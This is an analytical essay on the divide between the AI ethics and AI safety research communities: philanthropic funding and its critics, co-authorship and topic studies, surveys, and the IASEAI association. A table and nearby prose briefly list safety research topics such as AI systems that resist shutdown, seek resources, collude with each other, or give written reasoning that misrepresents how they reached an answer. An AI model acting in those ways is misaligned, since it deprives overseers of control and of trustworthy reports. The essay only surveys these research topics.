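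Critics objected first to conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy employee sat on its four-member board, and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. Critics also objected to the policies that might result. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would produce the wrong laws, and that licences would entrench the companies that could afford them.

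The people she criticised had answers to most of this:

- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or choose which offices they joined.
- Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the foundation also supported people who didn't share its worry about catastrophe, and that licences would burden the richest companies most, since smaller ones were building less dangerous systems.
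- Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy.
- A RAND spokesman said that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document qualifies the denial about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Levine and Raji can both be right about licences. Licences would cost the largest companies most, but a challenger that grew large enough to need one would find it hardest to afford. The suspicion that Open Philanthropy was working for Anthropic fits the evidence less well. In June 2023 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", while Sam Altman of OpenAI was in favour.

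Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That is too strong for the fellowship, since Horizon named its fellows and their placements on its website. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* described the fellowship as a way to give Congress expertise it lacks, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. The charge better fits an episode from that April, when Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a licensing proposal that he said about 40 congressional staff had seen, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final.

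Bordelon established that the fellows had access, but influence is harder to show. The senators' offices that replied to him said that the senators or their own staff made the decisions. Estimates of the money are also rough. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist groups were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but gave no source. Levine wouldn't say how much his foundation had spent on Horizon since its first grant.

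Ethics researchers also had access to government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one built by the former Google executive Eric Schmidt, had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* the year before. A few weeks before the report appeared, the Algorithmic Justice League, the American Civil Liberties Union and others had briefed Congress on AI and civil rights, and Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this alliance was outmatched, partly because it had less money and partly because the effective altruists were "so organized" and agreed with one another.

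### How AI safety recruited

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and her colleagues try to explain where that organisation came from. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They describe four practices that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Their example is a computer science student who joins a campus club out of concern about ethics, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company.

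Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student who cared mostly about animal welfare, joined the university's effective altruism club and came to worry about AI. In 2022 he founded a group on AI alignment, with a written plan to recruit widely and "funnel" the most promising people onward. He also planned to avoid approaching AI professors who did not share the group's concerns. By July 2023 about 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses. According to the Anchorage Daily News, similar clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses, and Open Philanthropy's fellowship could pay an undergraduate organiser up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for the group's expenses.

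This is a lot of money for running a student club, and people in AI ethics could reasonably resent it. But it doesn't show that the students adopted false beliefs for the money. Mukobi had changed his mind before the fellowship existed, and he said that rapid progress in AI during 2022 had made the warnings look prescient. 80,000 Hours also openly attributes much of the field's growth to deliberate recruitment and training.

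Money also attracted people who had little interest in the ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy a term free from teaching and treated them as ordinary grants, without asking what the donor wanted. She sees this as how a closed community spreads into the rest of academia. It could equally be described as donors funding some research by people who didn't share their beliefs, which is roughly what critics of the field had been asking for.

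Ahmed and her colleagues say they did not study AI ethics in the same depth, so it is hard to tell which of the four practices are peculiar to AI safety. Most academic fields have career advice and prizes, but publishing on forums is more distinctive. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped to teach a class on human extinction, noticed that writers revised their posts in response to comments, so the forums worked a little like peer review, but with the academic world "being cut out". *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which is closer to the safety side, makes a similar complaint. When somebody posted the opening of the Ahmed paper on LessWrong, the few comments were about how hard the abstract was to read.

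### How far money explains the hostility

Money explains much of how AI safety grew from a few dozen people into a field that senators consulted. Critics said that a rich foundation had helped to push extinction up the agenda, and Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, was proud of having done so. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, it wrote that its early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks, and went on to mention the Center for AI Safety. It had given the centre about $9 million in the months before the centre published its statement on extinction.

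Funding explains less about why the two groups disliked each other, because they seldom competed for the same money. Open Philanthropy was unlikely to fund DAIR, and the foundations behind the November pledge were unlikely to fund MIRI, so cutting one group's funding would rarely have increased the other's. Crawford's 2016 complaint about money came before the grants to OpenAI and CSET, and people did not need to be paid to take a side on whether language models understand anything.

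The money gave each group a reason to discount the other's arguments. An ethics researcher who knew that Moskovitz's foundation had paid for the think tank, the student club and the Senate fellow could treat their agreement as the opinion of one donor. A safety researcher who had read the *Grey Hoodie* figures could discount a fairness paper in the same way. Neither inference is reliable, because donors often look for people who already agree with them; Yudkowsky's fear of AI, for example, did not come from Moskovitz's money.

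A larger grant to either side would not have resolved the disagreement in Levine's 2023 reply to Gebru. He said that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response and that, like the theoretical risks, it came from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. But a program that turns down loans in poor neighbourhoods may be doing what the bank intended. Ethics researchers often consider that the worst case, and making the program follow its owner's intentions more reliably would not help.

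## What publication data show about the separation

Most researchers in AI ethics and AI safety never signed an open letter or wrote a magazine essay, but they did publish papers, which two pairs of researchers have used to measure how far apart the fields are. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes with whom and found that authors mostly keep to their own side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers are about and found, in seeming conflict, that the subjects are becoming more alike.

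### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of these cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords. In a test, the keywords also matched about half of the papers unrelated to either field, so they used a language model to discard irrelevant papers based on their titles and abstracts. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

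The keywords also determined each paper's field. Papers that matched only safety keywords were labeled "pure" safety, those that matched only ethics keywords were labeled pure ethics, and the rest were labeled mixed. Authors were labeled in the same way, based on their papers.

The main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people in the same field. Suppose Ana and Ben work on safety, and Carla, Dev and Eve work on ethics. Ana has written with Ben, Ben has written with Carla, and Carla, Dev and Eve have all written with each other. Four of the five links join people in the same field, so homophily is 80%.

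Each group also has its own share of internal links. Two links involve a safety researcher and one of them is internal, so the share for safety is 50%. Four involve an ethics researcher and three are internal, so the share for ethics is 75%. Both are below the overall 80% because the link between Ben and Carla counts once in the overall figure but also counts once in each group's figure, where there are fewer links in total.

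Roytburg and Miller's network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure would be about 50% if people in two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, so 83.1% looks like strong evidence of separation.

Part of the measured separation comes from the method. Only 27% of the 4,564 authors were pure safety and 22% pure ethics. The other 51% were mixed, and they account for every link between the fields, because a pure ethics author who co-wrote a safety paper would no longer count as pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated mixed authors when they calculated homophily, but their three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if every author was placed in one field or the other. They probably assigned mixed authors to the field they were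 closer to.

The same rule tends to put co-authors on the same side. If Ana and Ben have two papers each, including one they wrote together, half of Ana's record is identical to half of Ben's. Any two subjects would show fairly high homophily on this measure, even two as close as translating text and summarising it. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels and by rearranging the links, but both checks break the connection between a paper's label and the people who wrote it, so neither removes the problem. Comparing safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring subjects would have been more informative.

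The mixed authors are the study's best evidence against two closed communities, but one paper that mentions both jailbreaking and bias is enough to put an author in this group. The keywords also define the fields loosely, with "testing" and "explainability" counted as safety and "hate speech" and "copyright" as ethics. Someone who tests chatbots but doesn't know of Bostrom would count as a safety researcher. The data also leave out MIRI's unpublished work and anything that appeared only on a blog or as a preprint. They describe engineers and social critics at academic conferences better than they describe the people who argued about the pause letter.

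### Distance and go-betweens

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors through their co-authors. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Eve, then Ana is three steps from Eve. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% Roytburg and Miller expected if the safety and ethics labels were random.

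| Connected within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author was slightly more likely to reach a random safety author than a random ethics author. Much of the apparent gap between the fields comes from weak connections among ethics authors, since safety authors are well connected to each other. The probability of reaching an author in the other field was 2.4 percentage points below the average of the two within-field probabilities at five steps. At seven steps it was 1.0 point below, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

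The expected 21.5% is also higher than any average of the three columns consistent with the group sizes. Roytburg and Miller probably included the mixed authors when they shuffled the labels. Mixed authors probably have more co-authors than others, and if so, the 21.5% overstates how close safety and ethics authors would be without a divide.

Roytburg and Miller's best-known claim is that a few people connect the two fields. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when Roytburg and Miller kept every link in place and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the paths. Academic networks generally have a few very prolific people whom many paths run through. The 1.7-point difference may be real, but it accounts for little of the concentration.

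Roytburg and Miller's figures contradict their further claim that connections between the fields collapse much faster than in their comparison networks once the busiest authors are removed. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the network with shuffled labels and 59 in the network with rearranged links.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the table behind that percentage counts authors. The mistake is still in the published version of July 2026.

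The study also can't show when the fields separated, because it begins in 2020, two years after the first FAT* and AIES conferences, and combines all six years into one network. That network would look much the same whether the two groups had drifted apart or, as Bender says, had never been together.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between the two sets rose over the years. When they compared each field's papers with the average paper in the other, safety papers were moving towards ethics, but not the reverse.

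They warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of this by making scientific prose more uniform. That doesn't easily explain why only one side moved, unless the tools produce prose that is closer to that of ethics papers. The mix of safety papers may also have changed. The safety set includes work from policy organisations such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and if their share grew, safety would look more like ethics even if no individual researcher had changed subject.

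One of the two also read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risk categories. The table shows some of the counts.

| Ethics papers on | Number | Safety papers on | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 | Poor choices in designing a model | 282 |
| Lack of good ways to measure fairness | 319 | Wrongly specified goals or rewards | 145 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 | Inputs unlike the training data | 140 |
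| Corporate capture of regulation | 75 | Instrumental goals, such as gaining resources | 120 |
| Abuse of crowdworkers and data workers | 16 | AI that improves itself | 37 |
| Job losses and wage polarisation | 15 | Systems that resist shutdown | 34 |
| Energy use and carbon from AI | 14 | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 21 |

The public dispute was mostly about the topics in the bottom rows. *Stochastic Parrots* opened with carbon emissions, and Hanna and Bender's list of real harms included those done to the people who label toxic text, but few ethics papers were mainly about either. Safety critics of the AI companies talked about machines that nobody could switch off, a minority subject in safety research. One reader classified the papers from their abstracts, and a paper on biased hiring software might reasonably count as a paper about labour too, but the differences are large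 enough that a second reader would probably find the same pattern.

Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field's research. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, data that companies collect without consent, or people who have no way to contest an automated decision. Safety researchers did nearly all the work on outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, groups of AI systems that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involved the people a system affects in designing it, which safety researchers almost never did.

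Other subjects appear in both fields, including misleading benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. But researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers want explanations so that somebody can hold a system's owner accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. For example, a bank customer refused a loan needs the first kind of explanation, and a diagram of the model's internal circuits won't help her much.

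### Separate people, similar subjects

The two findings are compatible because people choose co-authors from among their supervisors, colleagues and friends, who change slowly, but choose subjects partly based on what the technology is doing. Since ChatGPT's release, both fields have been studying the same few products. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could each write a paper this year on whether a chatbot can be tricked into helping a criminal without ever meeting.

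Researchers in the two fields might also never read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that one field will rediscover ideas from the other without citing them. Neither team counted citations between the fields. Roytburg and Miller left them out deliberately because people cite papers for many reasons. That is fair, but citations would be the most direct way to tell whether one field borrowed an idea or arrived at it independently. The two teams also studied different collections, with only FAccT and AIES common to both, so it's risky to combine their results.

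Surveys provide a little evidence about attitudes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Yet 77% of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time. The survey had no separate group for ethics researchers.

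The larger survey, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found that 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority. But it defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, which could include an audit like *Gender Shades*. About 55% also attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding. Many researchers must therefore have wanted more work on the risks while thinking that the public was worried for the wrong reasons. Measuring the divide itself would require asking FAccT authors and researchers at safety organisations the same questions.

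### Four ways of handling the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people in the two fields deal with each other:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side, for instance by attributing bad motives to the founders of AI safety or by dismissing ethics as not technical. They think confrontation can expose hidden assumptions when people have done their reading, but that it often just puts newcomers off.
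- Disengagement means refusing to discuss the tension, often in the name of neutrality or of getting on with technical work.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing a conference or committee while talking past one another, as at AIES in 2018.
- Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements openly and working together on selected problems anyway, for example by designing tests of a system jointly.

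They favour the last, specifically work on "bridging problems", which are questions that both fields need answered. They leave aside the harder task of reconciling communities or philosophies. This is close to what Stix and Maas wanted from policy, but through research rather than legislation.

The four modes are a sensible classification, but they don't come from the data. The 3,550 abstracts provide no evidence that bridging works better than confrontation, or that it works at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would dilute regulation or give a company cover, which is roughly how Gebru and her co-authors saw the pause letter. The study also sets aside funding and moral philosophy, two of the most likely causes of the hostility. It excludes "sociotechnical safety", the subject of Lazar's 2023 meeting at Stanford, because Gyevnár and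 Kasirzadeh found it unclear how this differs from existing safety work. One would expect the two fields to overlap most there, so the study may underestimate the overlap.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Both teams point to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) as a place where the fields could meet. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group and IASEAI member, the association grew out of the Bletchley summit. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association registered as a non-profit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members.

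The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI involves people from both sides. They include Russell, one of the experts the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the pause letter, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply to it and sits on the association's council. doc.surf's *international association for safe and ethical ai*, an online reference page and not a strong source, lists Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson on the steering committee with Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. It does not list Gebru or Bender. Eight years after Crawford called the fear of superintelligence a distraction, she was apparently willing to share a committee with one of the best-known people who had that fear, though that doesn't mean she had changed her mind.

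The first conference took place in February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, and the OECD announced Geoffrey Hinton as one of the speakers. It ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, at UNESCO in February 2026. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel there on human values and social norms, which included research on human rights and democratic values. The programme therefore included ethics, but a list of speakers can't show whether any safety researchers were in the audience.

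The association also takes money from one side of the old dispute. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1.85 million for the association's general costs in a grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and another $1.95 million in a second notice (2026). People who think donors set the agenda of AI safety will find this suspicious. The association's supporters could answer that some of the institute's critics hold seats in the body it is funding.

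Roytburg and Miller noticed that the association, which published their paper in its proceedings, still put safety and ethics in separate tracks in its call for papers. They suggest tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also want shared tests that require a model to treat different groups fairly while resisting attempts to trick it.

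The shared test is the better idea because it could reveal cases where making a model harder to trick also makes it less fair, which researchers in both fields would want to know about. Compulsory co-authorship would reduce the 83.1% figure, since every such paper would link the two fields. But an author can add a name to a paper without learning anything from that person, so the rule would make co-authorship a worse measure of whether the two fields were working together.
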